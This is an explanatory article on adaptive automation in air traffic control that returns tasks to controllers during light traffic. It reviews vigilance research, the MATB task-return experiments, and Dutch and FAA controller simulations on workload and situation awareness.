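# Adaptive automation that returns tasks to air traffic controllers when traffic is light

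## What it means to return tasks to a controller in light traffic

In adaptive automation, the system changes its share of the work during operation or proposes the change. Researchers have proposed that in air traffic control, the computer take on more work when a controller is busy and temporarily return an automated task when traffic is light. The computer could continue the task alone, but returning it is meant to keep the controller alert and aware of where the aircraft are and where they are going. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, usually discuss this task return under the heading of adaptive task allocation.

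Like adaptive automation, adaptable automation shifts work between person and machine, but only when the operator chooses. Cruise control is adaptable because the driver switches it on and off. It would be adaptive if it switched itself off on an empty road to keep the driver awake.

### The controller's work and the machine's share of it

A radar controller looks after a block of airspace called a sector. Each aircraft in it appears on a screen beside a small block of text showing its call sign, altitude and speed. The controller keeps aircraft at least a required distance apart and puts arrivals in order so that they reach the runway safely spaced. The controller also issues clearances, which are instructions and permissions for pilots to climb, turn, slow down or continue. When an aircraft reaches the edge of the sector, the controller hands it off to a colleague in the next one. Much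 of this work depends on predicting flight paths, which places a high demand on the controller, according to the US National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of human factors in air traffic control.

Machines can do several of these tasks, and it helps to divide them by the kind of thinking involved. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In radar control, the stages look roughly like this.

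| Stage | What the controller does by hand | What a machine can do |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Reads positions and altitudes, listens to pilots, keeps flight records up to date | Tracks aircraft and updates the displays |
| Analysing it | Projects flight paths and looks for pairs that will come too close | Warns of a predicted conflict, shows the expected order of arrivals |
| Deciding | Chooses which aircraft to turn, slow or climb | Recommends a way out of the conflict |
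| Acting | Speaks the clearance, hands the aircraft to the next sector | Sends the clearance as a digital message, hands off automatically |

Automation reached the upper rows of the table first. The National Research Council noted that American controllers have had software that predicts conflicts since the 1960s, but the software gave no advice, so controllers had to work out their own response. Automatic handoffs were an early exception in the bottom row. Many controllers distrusted them at first but accepted them after finding that they saved work. The council's sequel, *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), counted joint problem solving and negotiation among controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers as human strengths worth preserving.

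A designer also has to choose the level of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does. The engineer Thomas Sheridan drew up a ten-step scale. At step 1 the human does everything. At step 4 the computer suggests a single course of action, at step 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at step 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a set time. At step 10 it acts alone and ignores the human. Most systems stay at one step for each function. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes much of the lost efficiency and safety that researchers have found in automated systems to fixing the type and level of automation in advance.

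When the level of automation can change, "returning a task" may mean several things, which differ a good deal in how much thinking they give back to the controller. The computer might stop searching for conflicts and leave the whole search to the controller. It might keep searching but stop recommending solutions. Or it might just drop from step 6 to step 5, so that it acts on a proposal only after the controller has reviewed and approved it.

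### Why a controller who only watches may miss a fault

The argument for returning tasks to controllers is that they may monitor automation poorly when it does most of the work. Their remaining job is then to notice its failures, which are rare and come without warning. This requires vigilance, the ability to stay attentive to rare events over a long watch. In laboratory tasks, people detect fewer events, and more slowly, as the watch goes on, with most of the decline in the first half hour.

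Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone looked for the same decline on something closer to a radar screen, in a 1989 experiment that the National Research Council describes. University students watched 16 aircraft for two hours, and nine problems appeared in each half hour. In some, the letters XXX replaced an aircraft's altitude, as if its transponder had failed. The students caught all of these, in about nine seconds on average. In others, two aircraft on the same path showed the same altitude. The students missed about 4 percent of these in the first hour and 13 percent in the second, and the time they took to spot the rest grew from about 19 seconds to about 28.

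A row of Xs is obvious, but a person notices a shared altitude only by continually comparing one data block with the others. A computer that has begun to make bad decisions without obvious signs would be more like the shared altitude. The events also came every three or four minutes, far more often than one would expect a serious automation failure, and people are generally better at detecting frequent events than rare ones.

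This result still calls for caution, because the participants were students and had nothing to do but watch. When Ross Pigeau and colleagues tested 16 experienced military radar operators at their own consoles, detection slowed over the watch only for aircraft without transponders, with one size of sector, on the night shift. The council knew of no evidence that controllers' vigilance fell significantly within the two hours they could then spend at a position. But those controllers still did most of the job by hand, so their record is a poor guide to a controller whose automation leaves little to do but watch.

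A controller who notices a fault must also know enough about the traffic to deal with it. This knowledge is called situation awareness, and it involves perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. A 1994 report by the FAA, the agency that runs American air traffic control, treats situation awareness as separate from decision making but as the critical input to it, so even a very experienced controller can decide wrongly on an incomplete picture. Automation can make the picture less complete because people remember a change better when they make it themselves than when they watch something else make it. In an early British study of computer advice for controllers, David Whitfield and colleagues reported that controllers lost some of their mental picture of the traffic and tended to rely on the computer's solutions when they were busy and short of time. However,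 a long series of studies found no support for the common fear that replacing handwritten flight strips with electronic ones would weaken controllers' memory of the traffic.

An operator is out of the loop when he or she has watched automation for so long that noticing a fault or taking over has become harder. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of its 2003 design standard, treats this as a problem designers should prevent. It requires that users have an active role "through relevant and meaningful tasks" at every level of automation, because nobody can stay aware of a system passively. It also warns that reducing workload may bring no advantage where workload is already low. The standard does not require the active role to vary with traffic, so a designer could satisfy it by permanently leaving the controller one worthwhile task.

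Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found in the early 1990s that people were very good at catching automation failures when monitoring was their only task. They did worse when they also had other tasks to perform by hand, apparently because they then relied on the automation and looked at it less. This complicates the idea that idleness causes missed faults. It suggests that returning a task could make monitoring worse while the controller is doing that task, by drawing their eyes away from whatever the computer is still doing. Any benefit would have to come from the returned task itself, which the controller now does by hand, or appear later. In a 1996 experiment on task return, the researchers looked for a benefit after the manual work had ended.

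### From adaptive aiding to task return

An older, related idea is adaptive aiding, which gives the operator automated help only when demand is high. The engineer William Rouse was publishing on it in 1976, and in 1988 he described what was by then a long programme of experiments and theory. In his account, the computer should step in only when the person needs help to meet the requirements of the job. The rest of the time the person works unaided and so stays "in the loop".

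Rouse's scheme already returns tasks in a sense, since the help stops when the controller no longer needs it. But Rouse assumes that controllers normally work manually, so when traffic is light, a controller under adaptive aiding does the job without anyone having to arrange it. Task return is meant to solve the problem that arises when automation normally does the work and the controller spends quiet periods watching it.

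By the early 1990s researchers were working on that problem, at first mainly for aircraft cockpits. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) collects seven papers from a US Navy programme that aimed to keep a pilot's workload at the best level, rather than simply to lower it. Morrison's definition of adaptive automation requires the machine to have some freedom to change the automation's form on its own. The programme studied how often the changes should come. In long-cycle adaptive automation, which is task return in its basic form, the machine runs a function for a long period, the human takes it over for a short one, and then the machine resumes. The papers also distinguished between shifting a whole task to or from the pilot, shifting part of it, and leaving it with the pilot in a changed form, for example by letting the pilot speak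 a command instead of entering it by hand.

The same system can aid controllers when demand is high and return tasks to them when demand is low. Writers often mention the two together, but the arguments for them are separate. Aiding guards against overload. It should help at once with the work the controller is struggling to finish, and if it comes too late, the controller is left with too much to do. The purpose of returning tasks is to protect against the effects of watching for long periods. Any benefit appears when something fails, perhaps long after the controller has given the task back to the computer. A badly timed return adds work for someone who may just have become busy.

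Returning a task to the controller also has a drawback that aiding does not, because the computer may well have been doing the task better than the controller will. To keep the controller alert, an airline may have to accept a slightly less efficient route during a spell of manual control, and others may be harmed if the controller makes an error that the computer would have avoided. Evidence that aiding works when traffic is heavy is therefore not enough to show whether return is worthwhile when traffic is light. Any scheme in which tasks move back and forth also faces a further objection. The National Research Council warned that a flexible division of work can leave it unclear who is in charge at a given moment, and in air traffic control it is extremely dangerous for each party to believe the other is handling a conflict.

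### Light traffic, low workload and low vigilance

Proposals for task return tend to refer to quiet periods without explaining what they are. Traffic is light when there are few aircraft in the sector. Mental workload is low when the work takes up little of the controller's mental capacity. Vigilance is low when the controller has become less able to notice a rare event. Each of these conditions can occur without the others.

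Traffic is an unreliable measure of workload, partly because controllers adjust how they work. Jean-Claude Sperandio showed in 1971 that when traffic rose unexpectedly, controllers spent less time on each aircraft, so their workload did not rise in proportion to the number of aircraft. Controllers also drop minor tasks, widen the spacing between aircraft or ask a colleague to take something over. Weather, awkward crossing routes and a mix of fast and slow aircraft can make even a small number of flights hard to handle. Radio calls and keystrokes are unreliable measures too, since they may reflect little of the effort that goes into solving a problem.

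Workload and vigilance do not always rise and fall together, partly because watching is hard work. Joel Warm and colleagues found that people rate even simple watching tasks as highly demanding, about as demanding as problem solving, although researchers had long assumed these tasks were easy because they were boring. People monitoring a simulated air traffic display reported lower workload when they had advance notice of a conflict, even though the notice left them with less to do, so boredom alone does not explain the strain. A controller with three aircraft on the screen may be working hard just to stay attentive.

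The number of aircraft in a sector is not a reliable measure of a controller's workload or vigilance. Suppose a controller has thirty aircraft on her screen, but the computer finds the conflicts, chooses the solutions and sends the clearances to the cockpits, and she has touched nothing for forty minutes. If she is conscientiously checking the computer's decisions, her workload may be high while her ability to spot a bad one is slipping. If she has stopped checking, both her workload and her vigilance are low. Now suppose a controller on a night shift has only two aircraft, but one is short of fuel and looking for somewhere to land. That controller is fully occupied and alert. A system that returned tasks whenever the aircraft count fell would return nothing to the first controller and interrupt the second. Choosing what to measure instead is a design problem in its own right, and Hilburn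 had good reason to vary traffic and automation separately in later simulations with controllers.

The distinction also matters when reading the accident and incident records that people cite in favour of keeping controllers busy. In 1990 the Canadian Aviation Safety Board examined 217 incidents and attributed 60 percent of the system errors to lapses in planning, judgement or attention. Most of the operational errors happened when traffic was not complex, and a study of American controllers found much the same. These are counts, not hourly rates, so if controllers spend most of their hours in easy traffic, many of their errors will happen there whatever the cause. Another analysis of Canadian errors, by Paul Stager and colleagues, linked those at low and modest load with the late night and early morning, when human performance is at its daily low. Some of those controllers may have been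 bored and others short of sleep. Returning a task might relieve boredom, but it does not make up for lost sleep.

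## Catching automation failures after a spell of manual work

The main evidence that returning tasks to people helps them notice faults comes from a flight simulation on a personal computer. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had participants watch over an automated engine monitor for three half-hour sessions. Some participants did the engine task themselves for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. The researchers then measured how many automation failures they caught after the computer resumed the task.

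Neither this experiment nor the ones that followed it used an air traffic task. The participants the researchers describe were pilots, graduate students or people with no pilot training, and none were controllers.

### The 1996 experiment

The participants used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA program that imitates parts of a pilot's job and presents three tasks at once. The tracking task is to keep correcting a drifting marker, and the fuel task is to switch pumps on and off to keep the tanks balanced. The engine task is to watch temperature and pressure dials for two engines and respond when one shows a malfunction. In the 1996 experiment, everyone did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand throughout. The researchers programmed the computer to do the engine task but miss some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

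The collection edited by Morrison describes the same laboratory's earlier work on monitoring alongside manual tasks. People with no pilot training caught more than 75 percent of malfunctions when they did the engine task themselves. When the computer did it, they caught only about 32 percent of the malfunctions it missed, and the drop was apparent after about 20 minutes. Eight experienced pilots showed a smaller drop, from about 70 percent by hand to about 55 percent with automation.

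The researchers compared three groups in the 1996 experiment. In the control group, the computer kept the engine task for the whole 90 minutes. In the "model-based" group, every participant took over the task after 40 minutes of automation, on the assumption that monitoring would have deteriorated by then. In the "performance-based" group, only participants whose detection rate had not met a criterion took over. After ten minutes of manual control, the computer gave a warning and resumed the task.

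Morrison's collection includes detailed results from what appears to be the same experiment. Eighteen people without pilot training took part, or six per group if the groups were equal. During the first 40 minutes, all three groups caught about 35 percent of the automation's failures. After the ten minutes of manual work, the two groups with task return caught about 62 percent. In the first ten minutes after the computer resumed the task, those two groups caught about 60 percent and the control group about 30 percent.

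The participants gave up the automation's help for only ten minutes out of ninety, about 11 percent of the time, and caught almost twice as many of its failures. They still missed more than a third. Experienced pilots, who missed fewer failures to begin with, also caught more after a spell of manual work.

The gain faded over the next 40 minutes. Summarising the research, Morrison and two colleagues wrote that detection returned to roughly its level at the start of the experiment and then declined at essentially the same rate as before. Manual work seems to have temporarily restored the participants' detection without slowing its later decline.

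The researchers therefore tried returning the task twice, in the fifth and eighth ten-minute blocks, to another group of people without pilot training. These participants caught more failures overall after the returns than before, and the researchers concluded that repeated returns could sustain the benefit for long periods. They suggested that designers base the interval on how many failures a person must catch, since a higher standard requires more frequent manual work. Repeated returns can add considerable manual work, however. If they continued at the interval used in this experiment, a person would do the task by hand for ten minutes in every thirty.

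The results may also not apply well to quiet traffic, because the participants were never idle. They had a tracking task and a fuel management task for the full 90 minutes, and both competed with the engine dials for their attention. The researchers were testing whether manual work helps people who neglect one task among several, whereas a controller in light traffic may have almost nothing to do. The automation also failed often enough for the researchers to calculate a detection rate for every ten minutes. A controller waiting for one failure in several months might do worse than these participants, both before and after a spell of manual work.

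The two groups with task return had similar results, but they may also have had nearly the same treatment. One paper in the collection gives the criterion as 57 percent, and the average participant was catching about 35 percent, so most of the performance-based group probably took the task back anyway. The similar results are therefore weak evidence against measuring each person's performance first. The early accounts differ in some details, with one describing four half-hour sessions and the others three, but they agree that the gain was large and that it faded.

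### Combining task return with help at busy times

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Brian Hilburn later tested task return together with adaptive aiding, in work published in 1999. This experiment comes closest to the proposal for controllers, because some participants took a task back while the rest of their work was easy. The participants were 24 pilots from Embry-Riddle University, ten with instrument ratings. They spent an hour on a version of the task battery with a more realistic engine display. Tracking was hard for the first 20 minutes, easy for the next 20 and hard again for the last 20, roughly like take-off, cruise and landing. In the control group, tracking errors and workload ratings rose and fell as the researchers had intended.

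An altitude hold helped the pilots by doing half of the tracking, so they had to correct the marker in only one dimension. During task return, pilots again did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. The researchers gave each of three groups of eight pilots a different schedule.

| Group | First 20 minutes (hard) | Middle 20 minutes (easy) | Last 20 minutes (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to workload | Altitude hold | Engine task returned | Altitude hold |
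| "Clumsy" | Engine task returned | Altitude hold | Engine task returned |
| Control | Neither | Neither | Neither |

Pilots in the matched group did better than the others on all three tasks and rated their workload lower. They also caught significantly more of the automation's failures, and this advantage lasted into the final 20 minutes, when the computer was doing the engine task again. Pilots in the clumsy group did no better than those who had neither kind of adaptation.

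This is good evidence that a combination of aiding and task return can lose its benefit when badly timed, but weaker evidence for task return alone. In the final 20 minutes, unlike the control group, the pilots in the matched group had recently done the engine task by hand. They also had the altitude hold making their tracking easier, which leaves more time for looking at the engines. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed one group with only the altitude hold and another with only the task return.

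The clumsy group's results are also hard to reconcile with the simple idea that manual work improves later monitoring. These pilots did the engine task by hand early on, then entered the easiest part of the flight with the altitude hold to help them. They should have been well placed to catch failures, yet they did not do significantly better than the control group. One possible reason is that they had not watched the automation long enough for their monitoring to decline, so there was no decline for the manual work to reverse. With only eight pilots in each group, the researchers could also have missed a moderate benefit.

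### How often a task can change hands

Researchers use the term "short cycle" for very different lengths of time. Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, used it for ten-minute blocks. They had 24 people without pilot training do three tasks manually, then two while a computer did the third, then all three manually again. Participants did better on the remaining two tasks during the automated block. When they took the third task back, they performed no worse than before the automation, and on average slightly better. Ten minutes of automation was apparently too short to weaken their manual skills.

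Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) tested automation cycles lasting only seconds in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation in adaptive function allocation*. Pilots did the engine and fuel tasks by hand while the tracking task switched between manual and automatic control at fixed intervals. They tracked more accurately when control changed every 15 seconds than when it changed every 60, but reported a higher workload. The researchers took this to mean that the pilots were working harder to get the better result.

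Gerald Hadley and colleagues at Old Dominion University ran a follow-up study with nine graduate students. The students tracked the marker for ten minutes at each of three cycle lengths while counting the occasional high tones in a stream of low ones. The researchers measured tracking error over each whole condition and over the first five seconds after a student took over from the computer.

| Control changed every | Overall tracking error | Error in the first five seconds after taking over |
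|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 10.9 | 23.3 |
| 30 seconds | 13.7 | 19.3 |
| 60 seconds | 14.0 | 17.8 |

The students did best overall with the 15-second cycle, but they also had the most trouble just after taking over. Their error in those first seconds was more than twice their overall error. They rated their workload as significantly lower only with the 60-second cycle.

The researchers also recorded the students' brain activity. When a person notices a rare event such as a high tone, a brain response called the P3 appears about a third of a second later. With the 15-second cycle, the P3 was smaller around changes of control, which suggests that the changes themselves were using up attention. Broader measures of the brain's electrical activity did not differ significantly between the cycles. Hadley and colleagues concluded that the extra workload of very short cycles might outweigh the improvement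 in performance.

An experiment in Morrison's collection found a similar problem with switches that were minutes apart. Participants switched the tracking task to automatic control between three and ten times in 20 minutes, and they performed worse when there were more switches. They chose when to switch in half the sessions, so some may have switched more often because they were already struggling.

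The research on very short cycles measured how well people perform a task that keeps switching between them and the automation, not whether they become better at noticing that the automation has failed. A controller could hardly search for conflicts in 15-second turns anyway, since finding a conflict may mean projecting flight paths several minutes ahead. The results are more useful as a warning about what should trigger a switch. A system that reacts to every small change in workload may pass a task back and forth so often that the controller spends much of the time recovering from the last switch.

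### Later tests of the gain

*Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance* (Stader, Leavens and colleagues, 2013) did not reproduce the 1996 result. The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to five groups. Four groups used either the original task battery or its successor, MATB-II, on either an old cathode-ray screen or a flat one, and took the engine task back halfway through. The fifth group used the original battery on the old screen and never took the task back. Taking the task back had no statistically significant effect on how many failures people caught.

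If the groups were equal, the group without task return had only 12 people, so the non-significant result does not prove that there was no effect. But the groups in the original experiment were apparently half as large, so a gain from 30 to 60 percent should have been easier to detect the second time, unless the participants varied much more in how well they monitored. Unfamiliarity with the method is also an unlikely explanation, because Mouloua worked on both experiments. The gain may be smaller than it first appeared, or it may depend on details of the set-up. Stader and colleagues found that monitoring performance differed significantly between the two versions of the battery, so the design of the display and the task can matter a good deal.

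In 2021 Avril, Cegarra and colleagues compared automation that kept its task for 90 minutes with automation interrupted by planned manual sessions. They tested both at four levels of reliability, from automation that never worked to automation that never failed. The researchers tracked where participants looked as they did three tasks at once, one of them automated.

Without manual sessions, participants spent less and less time looking at the automated task if the automation never failed, and more and more if it never worked. Both trends were much weaker among participants who had planned manual sessions. This fits part of the 1996 result, since manual work seems to have slowed the decline in attention to reliable automation. However, a person can look at a dial without noticing what it shows, so more looking does not always mean better detection.

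The two extremes are also poor tests of whether people catch occasional failures, because automation that never fails gives them nothing to catch and people can notice without vigilance that automation never works. The most important case for air traffic control is automation that fails, but very rarely. The evidence for better detection therefore comes mainly from the original laboratory, and neither later experiment confirms the gain at any particular level of reliability.

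### Why manual work might help

Where the gain did appear, the comparison groups rule out some explanations. Participants in the 1996 control group spent just as long on the simulation, so practice and time cannot explain it. The model-based group improved about as much as the performance-based group, although everyone in it took the engine task back regardless of performance. This counts against the explanation that the performance-based group tried harder because they took the task's return as a sign that they had been doing badly.

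Doing the task by hand may refresh a person's mental model, meaning their working knowledge of how the system behaves and what a fault looks like. In earlier work cited in Morrison's collection, Wickens and Kessel found that people detect a system's faults better when they are controlling it than when they are only watching. Morrison and his co-authors report that the benefit of manual work seemed greater for tasks such as fuel management, where the meaning of a reading depends on what happened before. A person who has been handling the pumps knows that history, so we would expect this pattern if manual work updates a mental model.

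In the engine task, a reading that signals a malfunction always means the same thing. The participants had already practised the task and had little to relearn, yet they caught almost twice as many failures after a spell of manual work. A refreshed mental model therefore probably does not fully explain the 1996 result. It could matter more to a controller, whose picture of the traffic goes out of date within minutes.

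Manual work might also help by breaking the monotony. This explanation seems more natural for a controller on a quiet shift than for the 1996 participants, who were already doing two tasks by hand and gained a third when they took back the engine task. The change of routine might still have made them more alert. Researchers could test this by giving one group a ten-minute rest and another group ten minutes of an unrelated task, but none of the experiments did so. If a rest worked as well as manual control, the case for returning tasks would be much weaker.

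Another possibility is that the manual spell reminded people that the automation could fail. Researchers call trusting automation more than it deserves "complacency," and trust seems to affect monitoring. Avril and colleagues found that when there were no manual sessions, participants who trusted the automation more looked at its task less. An earlier experiment in Morrison's collection also found that people caught more failures when the automation's reliability varied than when it was constantly high or constantly low. So giving people a reason to doubt the automation may keep them watchful without returning any work to them.

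It is less clear how the ten minutes of manual work would have given the 1996 participants such a reason. The computer was not doing the engine task during that time, so they could not see it make mistakes. They could see how often the engines malfunctioned, and might have realised that they had noticed far fewer malfunctions while the computer was doing the task. But manual sessions also slowed the drift of attention in the 2021 experiment when the automation never failed, so manual work can affect where people look even if they have not seen the automation fail.

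A simpler explanation is that people doing the engine task have to keep looking at the dials, and the habit persists for a while afterwards. This would explain why the gain occurs on a task that requires little understanding, and why it fades. It also fits the evidence on where people look. However, a change in trust could also fade, because people who miss a failure think the automation is working, so their confidence in it could soon return to its old level.

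To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to measure failure detection, gaze and trust together, and compare manual work with other ways of spending the same ten minutes. One group might watch examples of the automation's past failures, while another checked the dials on a fixed schedule without taking control. If either group later caught as many failures as people who had done the task by hand, controllers could get the same benefit while the automation kept doing the task.

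## Controller simulations that varied both traffic and automation

Experiments with controllers have mostly tested whether automation makes the work easier and whether this depends on the amount of traffic. Task return is based on the assumption that automation helps a great deal in heavy traffic and little in light traffic, so a controller gives up little by working without it in quiet periods. A series of Dutch simulations partly supports this assumption, but an American one produced nearly the opposite result.

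### The Dutch simulations

Between 1995 and 1997, Hilburn, Jorna, Byrne and Parasuraman studied how automated advice affected controllers' workload in simulated Dutch airspace. They used the Descent Advisor, which works out the best descent path for an arriving aircraft. It belongs to a set of NASA tools for scheduling and sequencing arrivals, and several American control centres were trying it out by 1998.

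Controllers worked with three levels of automation. At the lowest, they had only the traffic display and had to find and solve conflicts themselves. At the middle level the computer also detected conflicts, and at the highest it proposed solutions. Switching from the highest level to the lowest therefore gives controllers back both the search for conflicts and the first attempt at solving them.

In the 1997 work the researchers compared schedules that kept the automation fixed with one that changed it as traffic changed.

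| Schedule | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed manual | No advisor | No advisor |
| Fixed automated | Advisor | Advisor |
| Adaptive | No advisor | Advisor |

The adaptive schedule withdrew the advisor in light traffic. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn summarised the outcome in *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, edited by Scerbo and Mouloua (1999). Controllers' workload, measured physiologically, was significantly lower when they had the advisor only in heavy traffic than when they had it throughout or only in light traffic. This is the most encouraging result from controllers for anyone proposing to withdraw automation in quiet periods.

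The reason is less clear. Controllers had the same advisor in heavy traffic under both the adaptive and the fixed automated schedules, so its help then cannot explain the difference. Perhaps controllers who had handled the light traffic themselves knew it better when it built up, and could judge the advice more quickly. Or the advisor may have been a nuisance in light traffic, when a controller can solve a conflict faster than they can read and check a proposal. If so, withdrawing it would have made the quiet periods easier, whereas returning tasks is supposed to give controllers more to do.

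A third possibility is that the adaptive schedule mainly evened out the workload, partly by requiring more effort in light traffic. The researchers concluded that shifting tasks between person and machine could manage workload. They also thought designers might have to give up some of the workload reduction from automation to keep controllers involved.

In heavy traffic, controllers' pupils, which widen with mental effort, were about the same size under the fixed manual and fixed automated schedules. This result gives no positive evidence that permanent automation relieved controllers at the busiest times. However, the researchers suspected a ceiling effect, in which the work was so demanding under both schedules that the pupils had little room to widen further. If so, the advisor may have helped without the measure showing it.

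The adaptive schedule depended on the number of aircraft in the sector. This is reasonable in a simulation, where researchers can script the traffic so that more aircraft mean more work, but the count is a less reliable guide to workload in a real sector.

### Reading workload from the heart and the eyes

Researchers cannot measure workload directly, so they infer it from signs that also have other causes. Hilburn's laboratory, the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, used several of these signs together.

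| Measure | Usual sign of higher workload | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate variability | The intervals between heartbeats become more regular | Speaking and breathing |
| Pupil diameter | The pupils widen | The brightness of the room and screen |
| Scanning randomness | The eyes follow a more fixed route | A new display to check |
| Self-rating | The controller reports more effort | Familiarity with the tool, or dislike of it |

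Heart rate variability is the least intuitive measure because a lower value means more mental effort. Researchers look at the part of the variation that repeats about every ten seconds, which reflects the body's short-term control of blood pressure. Speech also affects this part, which makes it harder to interpret in a job where more aircraft usually mean more radio calls.

The pupil's response to effort is small compared with its response to light. Hilburn argued that pupil size can still be a suitable measure of effort in air traffic control simulations, because researchers can keep the lighting steady without making the simulation less realistic.

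Scanning randomness, or entropy, describes how hard it is to predict where a person will look next. If a controller's eyes always go from the radar screen to the flight list and back, the next glance is certain and the entropy is zero. If each glance is equally likely to land on any of four places, the entropy is two bits. A busy controller may scan the displays in a fixed order, which lowers entropy, but automation can also change the scanning pattern by adding something to look at. Entropy alone is therefore a poor measure for comparing controllers who have a new tool with controllers who do not.

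In the collection edited by Scerbo and Mouloua, Hilburn describes a Dutch experiment on digital messages in which the heart and eye measures worked as they should. Controllers sent clearances by clicking on an aircraft's label instead of speaking to the pilot. One interface made them send each part of a clearance separately and listed the replies in a table. A second showed the replies as icons, and a third also let controllers combine several instructions in one message.

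Heart rate variability and the pupil data both indicated more work in heavy traffic. Hilburn's text says at one point that workload fell as traffic rose, but this must be a slip, because he then writes that the pupil data also showed an increase. Heart rate variability indicated significantly less work with the third interface than with the first, and the pupil data showed a trend in the same direction. The statistics suggest that only about ten controllers supplied usable data, so the study could easily have missed smaller differences.

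Hilburn attributed most of the saving to combining instructions, and he reported it as an overall difference, not one confined to heavy traffic. Some automation may only remove a chore. Taking such automation away in quiet periods would give controllers more clicking without obviously improving their knowledge of the traffic.

### When controllers and their pupils disagree

In another 1997 experiment, Hilburn and three colleagues tested what happens when pilots, rather than a computer, take over much of the controllers' work. Under "free flight," pilots would choose their own routes away from airports and change them in flight. The controller would largely monitor traffic and step in only when two aircraft were about to come too close.

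Working controllers managed the same airspace under three conditions, each in light and heavy traffic: conventional control, free flight with advance notice of manoeuvres to the controller, and free flight without notice.

Hilburn had reason to expect free flight to be harder for the controller, because conflicts on fixed routes tend to arise at a few known crossing points. He drew ten aircraft on fixed routes. When he changed the direction of four of them, the possible conflicts became much harder to anticipate.

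Heavy traffic widened the controllers' pupils by 7 percent. Pupil size also suggested less work under free flight, and less again when aircraft announced their intentions, especially in light traffic, but these differences were only trends. The controllers also rated heavy traffic as harder, and in heavy traffic they reported significantly more effort under conventional control than under free flight without announced intentions.

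Pupil measurements and controllers' own reports both suggested that free flight was easier, at least in heavy traffic, but the results differed on advance notice. The pupil measurements suggested that controllers worked less hard when they knew what the aircraft were going to do, yet in heavy traffic they reported less effort without that information. One possible reason is that controllers who are told the aircraft's intentions feel obliged to check them. Without that information they can only wait and react, which may feel less burdensome but leave them less prepared.

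In a 2002 paper comparing the three fixed levels of help from the descent advisor, Hilburn again reported that physiological measures and self-ratings disagreed. That paper does not cover the adaptive schedule, so the evidence for withdrawing the advisor in light traffic still comes from physiological measures.

Hilburn favoured keeping both physiological measures and controllers' ratings. A tool that reduces effort by every physiological measure is of little use if controllers feel no benefit and leave it switched off. Jorna was warier of ratings, and argued that relying on users' acceptance alone can lead an organisation to drop a good design too early. Neither position settles which measure to trust when the two conflict. Both may be accurate but measure slightly different things, since pupil size responds to effort from moment to moment, while a rating can also reflect frustration, responsibility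 and the unfamiliarity of the situation.

Changes in workload are also harder to interpret when automation returns tasks to the controller. In heavy traffic, a fall in workload is normally good. In light traffic, the automation returns a task to give the controller more to do, so a rise in workload may mean that the scheme is working, or equally that the controller is struggling with an awkward change of control. Telling these apart requires a separate test of whether the controller notices faults, like the laboratory test that showed better detection after task return.

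### An American simulation with the opposite pattern

Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, tested 16 certified controllers for the FAA. The controllers came from centres across the United States and worked in an invented sector, so none already knew the airspace. They used operational equipment fed with simulated traffic.

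American sectors often have two controllers. The radar controller directs the aircraft, while the data controller traditionally gives immediate assistance. Each participant worked in both positions, with light and heavy traffic, and with three levels of automation:

- Without automation, the controllers used paper flight strips.
- With limited automation, they had electronic strips that indicated conflicts.
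- With full automation, they had a tool that looked for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and let them test a planned change before issuing it.

Even under "full" automation, the controller had to think of the solution. It was closer to the middle level of automation in the Dutch studies than to the highest, at which the computer proposed a solution.

The researchers measured situation awareness by questioning controllers about the positions, headings and clearances of aircraft, asking them to rate their own awareness, and having an expert watch over their shoulders. They measured workload with ratings made during the simulation and questionnaires completed afterwards.

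More automation and more traffic each generally lowered controllers' awareness and raised their workload. Where the experts saw a difference in performance, they rated it better with lighter traffic and more automation. With more automation, controllers could apparently do the job better even though they knew less about the traffic and found the work harder.

These findings can be reconciled. The experts judged visible aspects of the work, such as whether controllers set sensible priorities, acted in the right order and communicated clearly. A working tool that finds conflicts early can improve all of these. Poorer awareness may matter only when the tool misses a conflict and the controller has to notice it unaided. If so, good performance while the automation works is weak evidence that the controller is ready for it to fail.

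Workload may have been higher with the decision aid because controllers had to watch the aid as well as the traffic and compare its advice with their own plans. They had also only recently learned the tool, while they had used paper strips for years and could handle them almost without thinking. Some of the extra effort might disappear with practice. The controllers rated the fully automated simulations as more difficult and less realistic than those with paper.

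### Automation that helped in light traffic

Willems and Heiney concluded that in light traffic, the automation's benefit made up for what the radar controller lost when the data controller turned to the tool, but in heavy traffic it did not. Task return assumes the opposite, that automation is more useful in heavy traffic than in light traffic.

The division of work between the two controllers explains this. With automation, the data controller looked less at the radar display and more at the tool, but heavy traffic reversed this shift. When the sector became busy, the radar controller wanted traditional help immediately, so the data controller had to choose between giving it and planning with the tool. The researchers expected that controllers would probably not use the tool at such times unless the organisation changed their roles.

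Controllers also trusted the tool least in heavy traffic, although its algorithms had not changed. They may have had less time to check its predictions or less patience with it. Earlier research similarly found that many pilots switched automation off when they were busiest.

In light traffic, the controllers had time to use the tool for what it did best. With full automation, they spent considerably longer discussing traffic with the next sector in the light-traffic simulations than in the heavy ones. The researchers thought the controllers were using the spare time to work out detailed solutions and agree on them in advance. Workload ratings also fell during the light-traffic simulations but stayed about level in the heavy ones, which suggested that controllers in light traffic were catching up and planning ahead.

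This is a serious problem for a scheme that withdraws a planning tool whenever traffic is light. Controllers may get the most from a 20-minute forecast when traffic is quiet, because they have time to act on it. Taking the forecast away would leave them with more searching to do, but it might also prevent the planning that keeps a later busy period under control. The controllers who used the tool in light traffic were also making and negotiating plans, which is the sort of active role that task return tries to restore.

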